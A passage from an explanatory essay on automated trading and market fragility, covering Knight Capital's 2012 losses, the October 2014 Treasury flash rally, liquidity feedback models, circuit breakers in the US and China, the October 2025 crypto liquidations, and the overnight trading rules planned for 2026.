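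Knight's unwanted positions came to $6.65 billion, counting both purchases and sales, and grew by an average of about $2.5 million a second. An enforced limit of $100 million would have stopped the program after about 40 seconds. If losses grew in proportion to the positions, Knight would have lost about $7 million. A check comparing the orders leaving the servers with the orders coming in could have caught the fault even sooner, and the SEC criticised Knight for not having one.

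Knight's compliance staff reviewed the firm's controls in 2011 and concluded that they satisfied the rule, but had not considered what would happen if the servers malfunctioned. That October Knight lost nearly $7.5 million after a trading desk mistakenly used test data to set live prices, and it fixed that problem without looking for similar ones. One control kept orders within 9.5 percent of the best price, but it did not cover orders that arrived before the market opened for the opening auction, including the 212 that caused the trouble. Automatic limits still depend on human judgment, but people can exercise that judgment months before an emergency. Knight paid $12 million to settle what the SEC (2013) called its first enforcement action under the rule.

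Limits of this kind also apply to only one firm at a time. On 6 May 2010, many firms could have stayed within their own limits while their combined selling drove prices down. Stopping that requires a halt across a whole exchange. A price limit as wide as Knight's would also have let most brief spikes through, since those that Golub and colleagues studied averaged about 2.5 percent. A tighter limit would block genuine orders on volatile days.

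## The Treasury market on 15 October 2014: a crash without a large seller

Knight Capital's losses came from a faulty program, and the crash of 6 May 2010 began while a mutual fund was selling 75,000 contracts. On 15 October 2014, US government bond prices swung in a similar way within about twelve minutes. Investigators with detailed records of who traded found no sign of a malfunction and no order large enough to explain the swing.

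Traders usually quote Treasuries, the government's bonds, by their yield, the yearly return a buyer earns by holding the bond until the government repays it. The payments are fixed, so the yield falls when the price rises. On 15 October the yield crashed as bond prices shot up, then recovered as they came back down. A large trader responsible for the crash would therefore have been a buyer, but none was found.

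### Twelve minutes without news

Staff of five agencies, including the Federal Reserve, the SEC and the CFTC, reconstructed the day in a joint report with the U.S. Treasury (2015). They could identify the firms behind each order and time the order to the millisecond or finer. They compared the day with 16 others, four of them volatile.

At 8:30 a.m. the government published slightly disappointing retail sales figures. The yield on the ten-year Treasury fell 11 basis points in 25 minutes, though a surprise of that size would normally move it by about two. Many investors had borrowed to bet on rising interest rates and were already buying to close those bets, which may explain the strong reaction. The strangest move came an hour later, when there was no news.

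| Time | Ten-year yield |
|---|---|
| 9:33:19 | 2.02% |
| 9:39:39 | 1.86% |
| 9:44:35 | 1.99% |
| End of day | 2.14% |

A 16-basis-point drop in yield means the bond's price rose by roughly 1.4 percent. A share can move that much on an ordinary afternoon, but Treasuries are the safe asset against which traders price much else. The yield moved within a range of 37 basis points that day. Its range had been wider on only three days since 1998, each following a major announcement, such as the Federal Reserve's decision in March 2009 to buy Treasuries.

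The order book had thinned beforehand. Traders pulled their offers just before 8:30, as they usually do ahead of scheduled news, and put them back straight afterwards, but depth shrank again over the next hour. Between 9:30 and 9:45, depth in the ten-year bond was about 20 percent of that year's average for that quarter-hour, so each order would move the price about five times as far as normal. Trading volume in the same fifteen minutes reached six to ten times its usual level.

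Even so, anyone could trade at any moment, though only in small amounts. Prices did not skip levels the way Accenture's share price had in 2010, and the trading platforms cancelled no trades. Prices of the bonds and of Treasury futures also stayed closely linked, so a breakdown of arbitrage like the one Menkveld and Yueshen suspect in 2010 cannot explain the 2014 crash.

The two most suspicious orders, both near the start, were purchases of 3,000 ten-year futures contracts at 9:33:45 and 2,100 at 9:34:07, with face values of $300 million and $210 million. But orders of this size came regularly on other days without disrupting the market, and the price did not jump when these two arrived. They may have had a more gradual effect, since new offers to sell did not fully replace the ones they used up. Stop-loss orders played little part.

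The turn at 9:39 is just as hard to explain. As in the E-mini, futures traders could see only the ten nearest price levels on each side. As the price climbed, several large offers to sell 30-year futures, posted earlier, came into view. The price began to fall at about that time and never reached most of them. The newly visible offers could have led programs that trade on the balance between visible offers to buy and sell, like those Farmer and Skouras describe, to start selling, but the staff established only that the offers came into view at about the time the price turned.

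### Who traded, and who stepped back

The staff avoided the loosely defined term "high-frequency trader". Their closest category was principal trading firms, which trade their own money almost entirely by computer program. This category includes high-frequency traders and some slower firms. The other main group was bank dealers, who also used programs but did more of their trading by hand. The table shows each group's share of trading in the ten-year bond and its futures.

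| Market and group | Prices rising, 9:33 to 9:39 | Prices falling, 9:39 to 9:45 |
|---|---|---|
| Bonds: principal trading firms | 73.5% | 62.3% |
| Bonds: bank dealers | 21.4% | 33.6% |
| Futures: principal trading firms | 68.4% | 56.6% |
| Futures: bank dealers | 14.1% | 24.5% |

On an ordinary day, principal trading firms already did more than half of the trading, and a few of them dominated. On the bond platform, ten of the 37 firms accounted for 94 percent of the group's volume.

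Principal trading firms protected themselves by posting smaller offers while keeping a narrow gap between their buying and selling prices. Bank dealers instead moved their prices far from the market, and for short periods they offered no bonds for sale. Principal trading firms removed more depth in total because they had supplied most of it. They also supplied most of what was left, about 80 percent of the offers at the three best price levels in the bond market while prices rose.

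The same group traded on both sides of the price move. Some of its programs sold to eager buyers as the price rose, as market makers do, while others bought aggressively. The staff checked whether those purchases were hedges for the market-making programs and found that most instead added to an existing position. The buying and selling nearly cancelled out, so the group's net holdings barely changed, much as HFTs' inventories stayed small in 2010. As a group, these firms neither pushed the price up nor brought it back. The question of whether fast traders correct prices has no single answer when some of their programs resist a move that others add to.

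Bank dealers came back as prices fell. Their share of the offers near the best price rose from under 15 percent to around 30, and they sold actively. This fits the view that markets recover when slower traders return, but the dealers may also have returned because the market was already recovering.

Firms also traded with themselves more than usual. Self-trading happens when one firm is both buyer and seller, for instance when one of its programs accepts an offer posted by another. It made up 5.6 percent of trading in the ten-year bond and 2.7 percent in its futures on the comparison days, but 14.9 and 11.5 percent while prices were rising on 15 October. Self-trades changed nobody's holdings, yet they looked like real demand in the public data. In the bond market, they accounted for almost a fifth of the excess of aggressive buying over aggressive selling. Self-trading is illegal if a firm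 does it to deceive others. The staff made no finding on whether any firm had done so, and they could not tell whether self-trading had helped to move the price.

### How prudent decisions add up to a crisis

No large order explains the crash, so the most plausible explanation is a loop in which volatility makes order books shallower and shallower books increase volatility. Suppose a market maker is willing to lose $100,000 on a position before closing it. If the price typically moves 0.1 percent in that time, the firm can offer to trade $100 million. If the price starts moving 0.2 percent, the same loss limit allows only $50 million. Once all market makers have halved their offers, an order of a given size moves the price about twice as far. Programs that estimate risk from recent prices then measure higher volatility and reduce their offers again.

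Whether the loop dies out depends on how strongly market makers react. Let *v* be volatility as a multiple of its normal level, and let depth be 1/*v*^*c* of its normal level, so that a larger *c* means more nervous market makers. If orders keep the same size and all price moves come from them, then

volatility in the next round = *v*^*c*

Suppose a scare doubles volatility:

| *c* | Cut in depth when volatility doubles | Volatility in successive rounds |
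|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 29% | 2, 1.41, 1.19, 1.09 |
| 1 | 50% | 2, 2, 2, 2 |
| 1.5 | 65% | 2, 2.83, 4.76, 10.37 |

The scare fades if *c* is below 1 and grows if *c* is above 1. In the last row, less than a tenth of the normal depth remains after three rounds. The market maker with a fixed loss limit has a *c* of exactly 1, so an ordinary rule of risk management puts this invented market on the boundary between the two. A real market is somewhat more stable, because part of its volatility comes from news, which does not depend on depth, and because a price that has moved too far attracts outside investors. Faster trading shortens each round, which may last minutes for people at their desks and a fraction of a second for programs.

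Each firm is right to withdraw, given what the others are doing. Its offers make prices steadier for everybody, but it earns only the spread on its own trades. Staying also becomes more dangerous as others leave. If ten firms each offer $10 million of bonds, a $20 million purchase might take $2 million from each. If eight have left, the other two sell everything they offered, just before the price rises against them. Risk limits like those that would have saved Knight Capital can even add to the withdrawals, because they force firms to cut back at the same time.

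In *Endogenous Liquidity Crises* (2019), Fosset, Bouchaud and Benzaquen add a second motive, the fear of better-informed traders, which also underlies the idea of "toxic" order flow. In a standard model by Lawrence Glosten and Paul Milgrom, market makers stop quoting if they believe traders are so well informed that no spread, however wide, would let a market maker break even.

Fosset and colleagues tested whether the loop exists using futures on European shares and German government bonds from September 2016 to April 2017. They counted new offers and subtracted those that traders cancelled or used up. After prices had trended strongly in either direction for about 17 minutes, this net supply shrank over the next 50 seconds or so. The correlation for the share futures was about −0.3, which is noticeable but leaves most of the variation unexplained.

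They then simulated an order book in which traders post and cancel offers at random, with one addition:

cancellation rate = normal rate + α × (recent price trend)²

A very large order book eventually empties if α is above a critical value, and never empties if α is below it. In one version of the model the critical value was about 0.06. It was lower when traders judged the trend over a shorter period, so programs that react to the last few seconds can destabilise a market that would remain stable if people reacted just as strongly to the trend over the last hour.

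The sharp threshold is hard to reconcile with the rarity of real crises, as Fosset and colleagues discuss. For the model to fit, markets would have to sit just below the threshold or cross it only occasionally. They therefore offer an alternative in which the feedback strengthens disproportionately as disruption grows. Such a market is stable nearly all the time, until a chance run of events destabilizes it. They base the threshold itself on simulations and call it a conjecture.

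*Herding and Liquidity in Order-Book Markets. III* (2026), a newer simulation, suggests that traders' sense of what the asset is worth keeps the loop in check. The simulation can switch this sense on or off. With it fully on, the price stayed near its proper value of about 999 even when investors borrowed heavily, and it recovered from a burst of forced selling. When it was off and borrowing was high, the order book collapsed without any outside shock. This supports Farmer and Skouras's worry about markets full of programs that rely on others to judge value.

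### Did people do any better?

A common reply is that none of this is unique to machines. Many human dealers also withdrew in October 1987, when US share prices fell by more than a fifth in one day. Fosset and colleagues point out that US shares crashed about as severely on 28 May 1962, long before HFTs existed, as they did in May 2010. They add that large price moves are about as frequent as they ever were, after adjusting for overall volatility.

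The reply rebuts the view that human market makers would have kept trading. The 2014 records support this, since bank dealers, who relied more on human traders, at times stopped offering bonds altogether. But the reply doesn't address how much time everyone else has to respond when dealers withdraw. The 1987 fall took a full trading day, whereas in 2014 the yield had turned around in just over six minutes, before most investors could have known there was a reason to trade. Fosset and colleagues also mention that sudden jumps now hit many assets together more often than they did decades ago.

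The pound crashed in a similar way on 7 October 2016, at a quieter hour. It lost about 9 percent against the dollar in early Asian trading and soon regained much of it, according to the *Report on sterling "flash event" released by the Markets Committee* (2017) from the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves the world's central banks. Pound Sterling Live's *Flash crash of the Pound* times one phase of the move at about eight seconds, just after midnight in London. As in the Treasury market, investigators found several causes and no single trigger. Unlike in the Treasury market, automatic selling mattered a good deal, because traders had to sell pounds to hedge options and the fall set off stop-loss orders. Salmon (2017), then the Bank of England's head of markets, noted in his speech *Market Functioning* that both human and automated traders had withdrawn.

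### How much of the activity is self-generated?

Filimonov and Sornette (2012), in *Quantifying reflexivity in financial markets*, tried to measure how much of the activity in the E-mini has no outside cause. They used a Hawkes process, a model that seismologists apply to aftershocks, in which every event makes further events more likely for a while. The branching ratio *n* is the average number of events that each event sets off directly. If *n* is 0.8, an outside event leads on average to 0.8 others, which lead to 0.64 more, and so on, for a total of 1/(1 − 0.8) = 5, counting the first. Four of the five are self-generated, so *n* is also the self-generated share. At *n* = 1 the aftershocks never die out.

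Filimonov and Sornette estimated *n* for price changes in windows of 10 to 30 minutes, from 1998 to 2010. They found that it rose over the period and that growth in trading volume did not account for the rise. This looks like direct evidence that automation made the market respond more to its own price changes.

Hardiman, Bercot and Bouchaud disputed this in *Critical reflexivity in financial markets* (2013). *Hawkes processes in finance* (2015), a review of the field, summarises their objection. Filimonov and Sornette had assumed that an event's influence fades exponentially, but in real data it fades more slowly. A late response then looks like a new event from outside, which makes the estimate of *n* too low. After allowing for slow fading, Hardiman and colleagues found that *n* had stayed just below 1 throughout rather than rising. Hardiman and Bouchaud later got the same result with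 a method that makes no assumption about how influence fades.

The objection is convincing about the trend. If traders respond faster, more of their responses fall inside a short window, and *n* appears to rise even when the total number of responses is the same. The level of *n* is less certain, because a slow change in the amount of outside news can look like a lasting influence of past trades. Self-generated activity is also not the same as error. When a broker's program splits one pension fund's order into a hundred pieces, each piece can look like a response to the last. But if Hardiman and colleagues are right, the E-mini was close to the threshold for the whole period, and faster trading changed how soon responses arrive more than how many there are. That would fit the version of Fosset's model in which markets stay just below the threshold (Bouchaud is a co-author of both papers).

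### Treasury depth under stress since 2025

A recent episode shows the first half of the loop. After the US government announced unexpectedly high tariffs on 2 April 2025, Treasury volatility jumped and market depth fell to its lowest level since March 2023, according to *Treasury Market Liquidity Since April 2025* (2026), a post on the New York Fed's Liberty Street Economics blog. The ten-year yield rose from about 3.9 to 4.5 percent in roughly two days. The DESK reported in *Eighty percent of liquidity disappeared from long bond future post 2 April* that offers in long-term bond futures within ten price steps of the market totalled only about $500 million shortly after the opening on 7 April.

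Depth recovered quickly after 9 April, when the government postponed most of the new tariffs. By early 2026 liquidity was the best it had been since 2021. Fleming found in *How Has Treasury Market Liquidity Fared in 2025?* (2025) that the relation between liquidity and volatility was similar to that of earlier years, so the market had not become more fragile for a given amount of volatility.

Treasury liquidity worsened again in March 2026, when conflict in the Middle East unsettled interest rates. According to the Federal Reserve's *Financial Stability Report* (2026), the decline was in line with volatility and liquidity recovered within weeks, though depth in the two-year note remained low by historical standards. The report also describes how higher volatility reduces liquidity and lower liquidity increases volatility. By November volatility had risen again, according to 第一财经's *美联储发布重磅报告*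 (2026), a Chinese news summary of the report's next edition.

These episodes resemble the first row of the earlier table, where a scare fades. Unlike October 2014, each had an obvious outside cause, and in April 2025 the recovery followed a political decision to remove much of that cause. They also provide little evidence about what happens within minutes, because the New York Fed and the Federal Reserve plot depth as a five-day average, and twelve minutes make up less than half a percent of the trading hours in five days.

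## Trading pauses in three markets: US shares in 2015, China in 2016, crypto in 2025

A trading pause is the most direct way to give people time to correct an automated market. On 6 May 2010 the E-mini stopped falling when its exchange paused trading for five seconds. Pauses in share markets since then have lasted from five minutes to the rest of the day.

A pause is meant to work in two ways. Programs that sell because the price is falling have no new trades to react to, so they stop triggering one another's sales. Slower buyers also get time to hear about the fall, check that it is real and send orders. But a pause cannot create buyers, and it stops people who need to sell from selling. If traders see a halt coming, some may sell early to avoid being stuck.

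Heavy selling can also overwhelm a market and stop trading without any rule requiring a halt. After the crash of October 1987, a presidential task force argued that planned halts were far better than "the unavoidable circuit breakers of chaos and system failure". The *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021), by the US exchanges and the brokers' regulator FINRA, quotes this warning in its history of the rules.

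### The US rules in 2026

Limit Up-Limit Down (LULD) covers each share and ETF separately from 9:30 a.m. to 4:00 p.m. According to the LULD Plan's website, computers average a share's trade prices over the last five minutes to get a reference price, then draw a band around it. Trades must stay within this band, which is usually 5 percent either way for large companies and selected ETFs, and 10 percent for most others.

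Suppose the reference price of a large company's share is $25.00, so the band runs from $23.75 to $26.25. Heavy selling uses up the bids, and the lowest offer to sell drops to $23.75. Someone bids $23.60, which is below the band, so the bid cannot trade. The share is now in a "limit state". Trading continues if, within 15 seconds, buyers take everything offered at $23.75 or the sellers cancel their offers. Otherwise, the share's main listing exchange declares a five-minute pause on every exchange.

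During the pause, the exchange collects orders for a reopening auction, in which everyone trades at one price. It looks for the price at which the most shares can change hands. With invented orders:

| Price | Shares buyers want at this price | Shares sellers offer at this price | Shares that would trade |
|---|---|---|---|
| $24.50 | 5,000 | 40,000 | 5,000 |
| $24.20 | 20,000 | 35,000 | 20,000 |
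| $23.90 | 30,000 | 30,000 | 30,000 |
| $23.50 | 45,000 | 25,000 | 25,000 |

The share reopens at $23.90. Someone who sent a market order to sell gets that price too, instead of the next bid in a thin order book. The exchange can extend the pause by another five minutes if it needs to.

Moise (2023) explains that the two stages have different purposes. The 15 seconds are meant to keep a momentary gap in liquidity from moving the price far, while the pause allows for a real change in the share's value. The band would have prevented Accenture's one-cent trades in 2010.

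LULD reacts to fast moves more than to large ones. If a share falls steadily, its five-minute average is roughly its price two and a half minutes ago. A share losing 1 percent a minute is therefore about 2.5 percent below its average, which is inside a 5 percent band, and would have to lose about 2 percent a minute to reach the edge. The E-mini lost about 1 percent a minute between 2:40 and its low on 6 May 2010, so many ordinary shares might have kept trading that afternoon under LULD.

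A second rule stops the whole market. If the S&P 500 falls 7 percent below the previous day's close, trading in all US shares and share options halts for 15 minutes, and it halts again at 13 percent. Each halt can happen only once a day, and neither applies from 3:25 p.m. If the fall reaches 20 percent, trading stops for the rest of the day, whatever the time.

These thresholds are tighter than those of 2010, when the first halt required a 10 percent fall in the Dow. The Dow fell almost that far on 6 May, but even a 10 percent fall would not have stopped trading, because the crash came after 2:30 p.m., when the first-level halt no longer applied.

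### 24 August 2015: funds without a reliable price

The US stock market opened in disorder on Monday 24 August 2015, as fears about China's economy pushed down share prices around the world. SEC staff described the morning in an 88-page research note, and Hedge Fund Alpha's *Equity Market Volatility* reproduces its summary. The ETF analyst Dave Nadig called the note purely factual in *Key Findings on the SEC’s August 24 Data Dump* (2015).

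The E-mini had already fallen 5 percent, the most allowed before the share market opens, and was paused from 9:25 to 9:30. SPY opened 5.2 percent below Friday's close, was down 7.8 percent by 9:35, and was back above its opening price by 9:40. In the first 15 minutes, shares in more than a fifth of S&P 500 companies fell to at least 10 percent below Friday's close.

The number of shares available to trade near the best price was more than 70 percent lower than on ordinary mornings for the largest companies and more than 90 percent lower for ETFs, while trading volume was several times higher. SEC staff inferred that many sellers paid little attention to price. FA Magazine's *NYSE Arca Rules Partly Responsible for August ETF Rout, SEC Says* reports that market orders added to the selling.

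LULD paused trading 1,278 times that day. The TRADE's *Market opening failures increased summer volatility* places all of these pauses in 327 exchange-traded products, a category that is mostly ETFs. That cannot be quite right, because the SEC summary mentions a pause in the shares of one very large company. FA Magazine's figure of more than 1,000 pauses in the same 327 products, an average of more than three each, is easier to reconcile with the SEC summary.

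ETFs were hit hardest partly because dealers could not tell what the funds were worth. The New York Stock Exchange opened trading in some shares by hand on volatile days, and by 9:35 it had opened only 38 percent of the S&P 500 stocks it listed. The others traded elsewhere, but their official last price was still Friday's close.

Suppose a fund closed at $100 on Friday and all the shares it holds have since lost 8 percent, but half of them, by value, have not opened. A calculation based on official prices puts the fund at $96, though it is worth $92. The fund would then look cheap at $92, and a dealer could not be sure it was a bargain even at $80. Pausing the fund gave dealers five more minutes, but it did not make the unopened shares, whose prices they needed, open any sooner.

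Gerig and Murphy, in *The Determinants of ETF Trading Pauses on August 24th, 2015*, found that the pauses came from a jump in trading volume together with a withdrawal of liquidity. Funds that moved closely with the S&P 500 were more likely to pause, even though they should have been among the easiest to price and hedge, so the trouble extended beyond obscure funds.

The same outdated prices kept the market-wide halt from triggering. The published S&P 500 index used trades from each share's main exchange, so it still contained Friday's closing prices for shares that had not yet opened there, and it fell only 5.2 percent. Based on current trades, the shares in SPY were down 8 percent, more than the 7 percent needed for a halt. It is less clear whether a halt would have helped. It would have given the exchange time to open the remaining shares, but it would have lasted fifteen minutes, and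 SPY had recovered most of its extra loss within five.

LULD itself may have kept some funds' prices wrong. In 2015, if nobody traded in a fund's opening auction, LULD used the midpoint of the first bid and offer as the reference price, according to NYSE's fact sheet on the rules. Suppose a fund closed at $50 and is now worth $48, but the first bid is $30 and the first offer is $50. The reference price would be $40. The 10 percent band that applied at the opening would let the fund trade only between $36 and $44, so buyers willing to pay the fair price of $48 would trigger a pause.

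Since July 2016 the previous close has been the first reference price in such cases. In the example, even today's narrower 5 percent band would run from $47.50 to $52.50, which includes the fund's proper price. In February 2020 the exchanges also ended the extra-wide opening bands for some securities.

Some exchanges also changed how paused funds reopen. They now limit how far the reopening price may be from a starting point, and wait longer if the orders do not balance within that limit. In March 2020, two exchanges already used this process after market-wide halts, but Nasdaq did not. The MWCB Working Group found that funds with the longer process were less likely to be paused again within 5 or 30 minutes. The exchanges listed different funds, so the process may not explain all the difference. Nasdaq has since adopted it.

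### China's four-day circuit breaker

China introduced a market-wide circuit breaker in January 2016 after large price swings the year before. A 5 percent fall in the CSI 300, an index of large Chinese companies, halted trading for 15 minutes, and a 7 percent fall closed the market for the day.

On 4 January, the first day of the rule, the index fell 5 percent and trading halted. Seven minutes after trading resumed, the loss reached 7 percent and the market closed. On 7 January the index hit both thresholds again, and the session lasted half an hour. The regulator suspended the rule that day.

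US exchanges had made a similar mistake in 1997, when their rule was only nine years old and had never triggered:

| Day | First halt | Next threshold | Time from reopening to next threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| US, 27 October 1997 | 4.5% fall | about 7%, closed the market | 24 minutes |
| China, 4 January 2016 | 5% fall | 7%, closed the market | 7 minutes |
| US, 16 March 2020 | 7% fall | 13%, a second halt | Not reached |

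According to the MWCB Working Group, the accepted view of the 1997 trading halts was that the thresholds were too low and too close together, and that the prospect of the market closing for the day might have added to the selling after the first halt. Likewise, when trading resumed in China after a 5 percent fall, investors knew that a further fall of 2 percentage points might prevent them from selling until the next day.

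*Unintended consequences of market-wide circuit breakers in China* concludes that the halts delayed prices from adjusting and contributed to volatility. Two days of trading cannot show what would have happened without the halts, since share prices may have been falling anyway.

### The magnet effect

Economists use the term "magnet effect" for an approaching halt drawing the price toward the threshold. *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and Wang, 2017) shows how this can happen even if all traders are calm, well informed and able to trade at no cost.

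Their model has two investors who disagree about how fast a company's dividends will grow. The optimist borrows from the pessimist to hold more shares. This debt is tolerable while the market is open, because the optimist can sell some shares after each fall. If the market closes, the optimist cannot sell, and a large enough drop before it reopens would wipe out the optimist's wealth. The model's investors will not accept any chance of that, so the optimist must have no debt when the market closes.

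Only the pessimist can buy the shares that the optimist sells, so the price has to fall to what the pessimist thinks they are worth. Because both investors expect this, the optimist starts selling before the price reaches the threshold, and the price falls faster as it gets closer.

In the main example, the optimist starts with 90 percent of the wealth, the threshold is 5 percent below the opening price, and volatility from news alone is 3 percent a day:

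| | Without a breaker | With a breaker, at the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Daily volatility a quarter of the way through the day | At most about 3.2% | 6% |
| Daily volatility three quarters of the way through | At most about 3.2% | 4.5% |

The effect is stronger early in the day because the market would stay closed for longer. It is also stronger if the pessimist has less money, because the price then starts out close to the optimist's view and has further to fall when the pessimist's view determines it.

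A rough calculation shows what doubled volatility means for the chance of a halt. Suppose the index is one percentage point above the threshold and moves at random. At a volatility of 3 percent a day, its chance of touching the threshold within half an hour is about 23 percent. At 6 percent, it is about 55 percent. (This overstates the effect somewhat, because volatility in the model doubles only at the threshold itself.)

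Chen and colleagues did not claim that breakers do only harm. Their model market has no panics, faults or missing information, so a halt has little to fix. Even there, the breaker made the most extreme falls less common, though it made moderately large ones more common. The model also closes the market for the rest of the day, much as China's 7 percent threshold did. A 15-minute halt traps investors for much less time and should frighten them less.

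Chen, Petukhov and colleagues (2024) report in the published version of their paper that market data support the model. According to Vereckey's *The dark side of stock market circuit breakers*, they used E-mini trades from 2013 to 2020 to measure how far the market was from the nearest threshold. As the distance shrank, volatility and trading volume rose, and sharp falls became more likely.

A magnet effect would produce this, but volatility also tends to rise in a falling market without a circuit breaker. There were also few chances to observe the market near a halt. The MWCB Working Group counted only five days since LULD began in 2013 on which the S&P 500 fell at least 6 percent, all of them between 9 and 18 March 2020.

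### Four halts in March 2020

On four of those days, as the coronavirus spread, the index reached 7 percent and trading halted:

| Date | Time the index was down 7% | Lowest point of the day | Close |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 March | 9:34:13 | −8.0% | −7.6% |
| 12 March | 9:35:44 | −9.6% | −9.5% |
| 16 March | 9:30:01 | −12.2% | −12% |
| 18 March | 12:56:17 | −9.8% | −5.2% |

The MWCB Working Group saw no evidence of a magnet effect. It pointed out that the index kept falling after each halt and settled at levels unrelated to the 7 or 13 percent thresholds. On 11 March, the index fell 6.07 percent and then turned back without triggering a halt.

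Part of this reasoning is weak because a magnet effect concerns what happens before a halt, so where the index settled afterwards is weak evidence about it. One near miss doesn't refute the effect either, because in the model it makes a halt more likely, not certain. Three of the four halts are also poor tests, since they followed bad news overnight and came within six minutes of the opening, including one on 16 March after about one second of trading.

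Only on 18 March did traders have time to see a halt coming, because the market had been dropping for about two hours. Between 12:50 and 12:55, the quantities waiting at the best prices were close to January's level for most groups of securities, so liquidity had not fallen much as the index approached the threshold. This is evidence against a strong magnet effect, but it also weakens the case for the halt. Hui Chen told Vereckey that there were no obvious signs of dysfunction as the index neared the threshold in March 2020, and that the market would probably have been fine without the halts.

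The Working Group concluded that the halts had calmed the market, though its own members run the rules it was judging and it took advice from large trading firms. Price quotes did become steadier after the reopenings, and on most of the days more shares hit their upper LULD price bands than their lower ones. WFE, the exchanges' trade body, also reported that the halts had helped.

*Do Market-Wide Circuit Breakers Calm the Markets or Panic Them?* finds that volatility and bid-ask spreads rose immediately after trading resumed, but that investors bought more of the shares that had fallen hardest. This buying is better evidence than the fall in volatility that slower buyers used the pause, because volatility usually fades after a shock anyway.

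The halts also depended partly on people. The New York Stock Exchange opened a conference call each time a halt looked likely. CME does not receive the automatic halt messages for shares, so its staff waited for the announcement on the call and then stopped futures trading by hand, about a minute late. Traders exchanged about 4,400 futures and options contracts during these delays. A one-minute delay is tolerable in a 15-minute halt, but in 2010 the E-mini fell more than 1 percent in half a second.

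After the March halts, CME agreed to resume futures trading five minutes before share trading, so investors have a futures price to go by when they send orders for the reopening auctions.

### October 2025: forced selling without a common pause

Cryptocurrency exchanges never close, and no rule halts trading on all of them at once. On Friday 10 October 2025, after the New York share market had closed for the weekend, President Trump announced an additional 100 percent tariff on Chinese goods. Bitcoin, which had traded near $122,000 earlier that day, fell to about $105,000, and many smaller coins fell much further. Prices partly recovered within hours.

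Much of the selling was automatic. Crypto traders often use perpetual futures, contracts that follow a coin's price and have no end date. A trader puts up a deposit, called margin, and takes a position several times as large. If losses use up most of the margin, the exchange's program automatically closes the position, which is called liquidation.

Suppose a trader buys one bitcoin's worth of futures at $120,000 with $12,000 of margin, so the position is ten times the deposit. The exchange requires at least 1 percent of the original position, $1,200, to remain. It therefore liquidates the position after a loss of $10,800, when bitcoin reaches $109,200. In general, a position *L* times as large as its margin is liquidated after a fall of 1/*L* minus 1 percent:

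| Position as a multiple of margin | Fall that triggers liquidation |
|---|---|
| 5 | 19% |
| 10 | 9% |
| 20 | 4% |
| 50 | 1% |

The program closes a bet on a rising price by selling, so a 1 percent fall causes sales by traders in the last row, which can push the price low enough that the next group has to sell too. Stop-loss orders feed a fall in the same way, but unlike the liquidation of a borrower's position, they are optional.

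If the price falls too quickly, the exchange cannot sell in time. The trader's $12,000 is gone once bitcoin falls to $108,000, so if the best available price is $105,000, somebody has to cover the remaining $3,000. Exchanges keep insurance funds for this, but when a fund runs short or might, many exchanges turn to auto-deleveraging, which means closing the positions of traders who are winning. The exchange might pick someone who bet on a fall and settle that position at $108,000, even though bitcoin has dropped to $105,000. That trader gives up $3,000 of profit, and the exchange does not have to sell anything in the falling market.

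Forcibly closing winning positions protects the exchange but can harm the traders who steady prices. A market maker might own one bitcoin and bet on a fall with one futures contract, so gains on one offset losses on the other. If the exchange closes the winning contract, the market maker is left with an unprotected bitcoin in a falling market and may sell it. ETF dealers faced the same danger in 2010, when they feared that an exchange would cancel half of their trade. Several crypto exchanges, including Hyperliquid and Binance, forcibly closed winning positions on 10 October 2025.

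CoinGlass, a crypto data company, counted about $19 billion of liquidations in 24 hours, affecting more than 1.6 million traders. It was the largest total CoinGlass had recorded. CoinGlass warned that the true total was probably higher, because Binance, one of the largest exchanges, published at most one liquidation per second for each contract. Hyperliquid accounted for about $10 billion of the count, but it publishes every liquidation, which makes its share look larger than it was.

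The $19 billion is also the size of the positions, not the money their owners lost. At ten times leverage, traders would have put up about $1.9 billion to hold positions of that size. The total doesn't measure how much of the fall the liquidations caused, since prices would have dropped on the tariff news anyway.

Prices on different exchanges diverged, as they had in 2010. USDe, a token meant to be worth one dollar, fell to about 65 cents on Binance but stayed much closer to a dollar elsewhere. Binance used its own market's prices to value the tokens that customers had put up as margin, so some customers lost positions because of this local drop. Binance later paid about $283 million in compensation. As with the trades cancelled in 2010, people repaired some of the damage, but only after the programs had finished.

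### What a pause needs in order to work

| Case | Trigger | Did linked markets stop together? | Who used the time? |
|---|---|---|---|
| US, August 2015 | Each security's own price band | No: funds paused while many of their shares traded | ETF dealers had little to go on until the shares opened |
| China, January 2016 | Fall in the index | Yes, across the share market | Sellers, to judge by the next seven minutes |
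| US, March 2020 | Fall in the index | Yes, with futures about a minute behind | Some buyers of the hardest-hit shares |
| Crypto, October 2025 | No common pause; margin limits forced sales | No | Nobody had any |

China's pause failed in 2016 even though it stopped linked markets together. The 15-minute halt gave buyers time to arrive, but everyone could also see that the next threshold was 2 percentage points away. In the US in August 2015, the main problem was that dealers needed prices that pausing trading in a fund could not provide.

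The trigger matters too. *Price Dynamics with Circuit Breakers* finds in a model that a halt triggered by high volatility attracts prices less than one triggered at a fixed level, because traders don't know in advance the price at which trading will stop. Traders would also have found it hard to sell in anticipation of CME's five-second pause in 2010, because it depended on other traders' stop-loss orders, which they could not see.

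A simultaneous pause across exchanges might have slowed the liquidations of October 2025, but it would be hard to arrange. If only one exchange stops, bitcoin's price keeps moving elsewhere, and many of the exchange's customers may have lost their margin by the time it reopens. To avoid this, exchanges in different countries would have to stop together, including some that run largely on automatic software.

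### Trading through the night

US share trading is moving closer to crypto's hours. Nasdaq and NYSE Arca scheduled an overnight session from 9 p.m. to 4 a.m. Eastern time, starting on 6 December 2026, which leaves a one-hour break on a trading day. Until then, overnight trading was available only through brokers and private venues. ABC News' *US stock markets to launch overnight trading late Sunday* (2026) cites an estimate that it made up 0.8 percent of all share trading in the second quarter of 2026, up from 0.1 percent in 2021. Overnight order books are therefore likely to be thin.

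LULD's five-minute pauses do not apply at night. MarketWatch's *You will soon be able to trade stocks almost all day long* (2026) describes a fixed price band instead, based on the 4 p.m. close and the last full-sized trade before 7:30 p.m. The upper limit is 20 percent above the higher of those two prices, and the lower limit is 20 percent below the lower. A share that closed at $100 and last traded at $104 could trade between $80 and $124.80. An order outside the band will not trade, but trading inside it continues.

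The overnight rules thus keep LULD's protection against absurd prices but drop the pauses that give people time to react. According to PolicyRisk's *NYSE Arca Launches Overnight Trading Hours*, NYSE Arca also rejects market orders overnight as a precaution, so every seller has to set a minimum price. Market orders accounted for some of the worst trades in 2010 and 2015.

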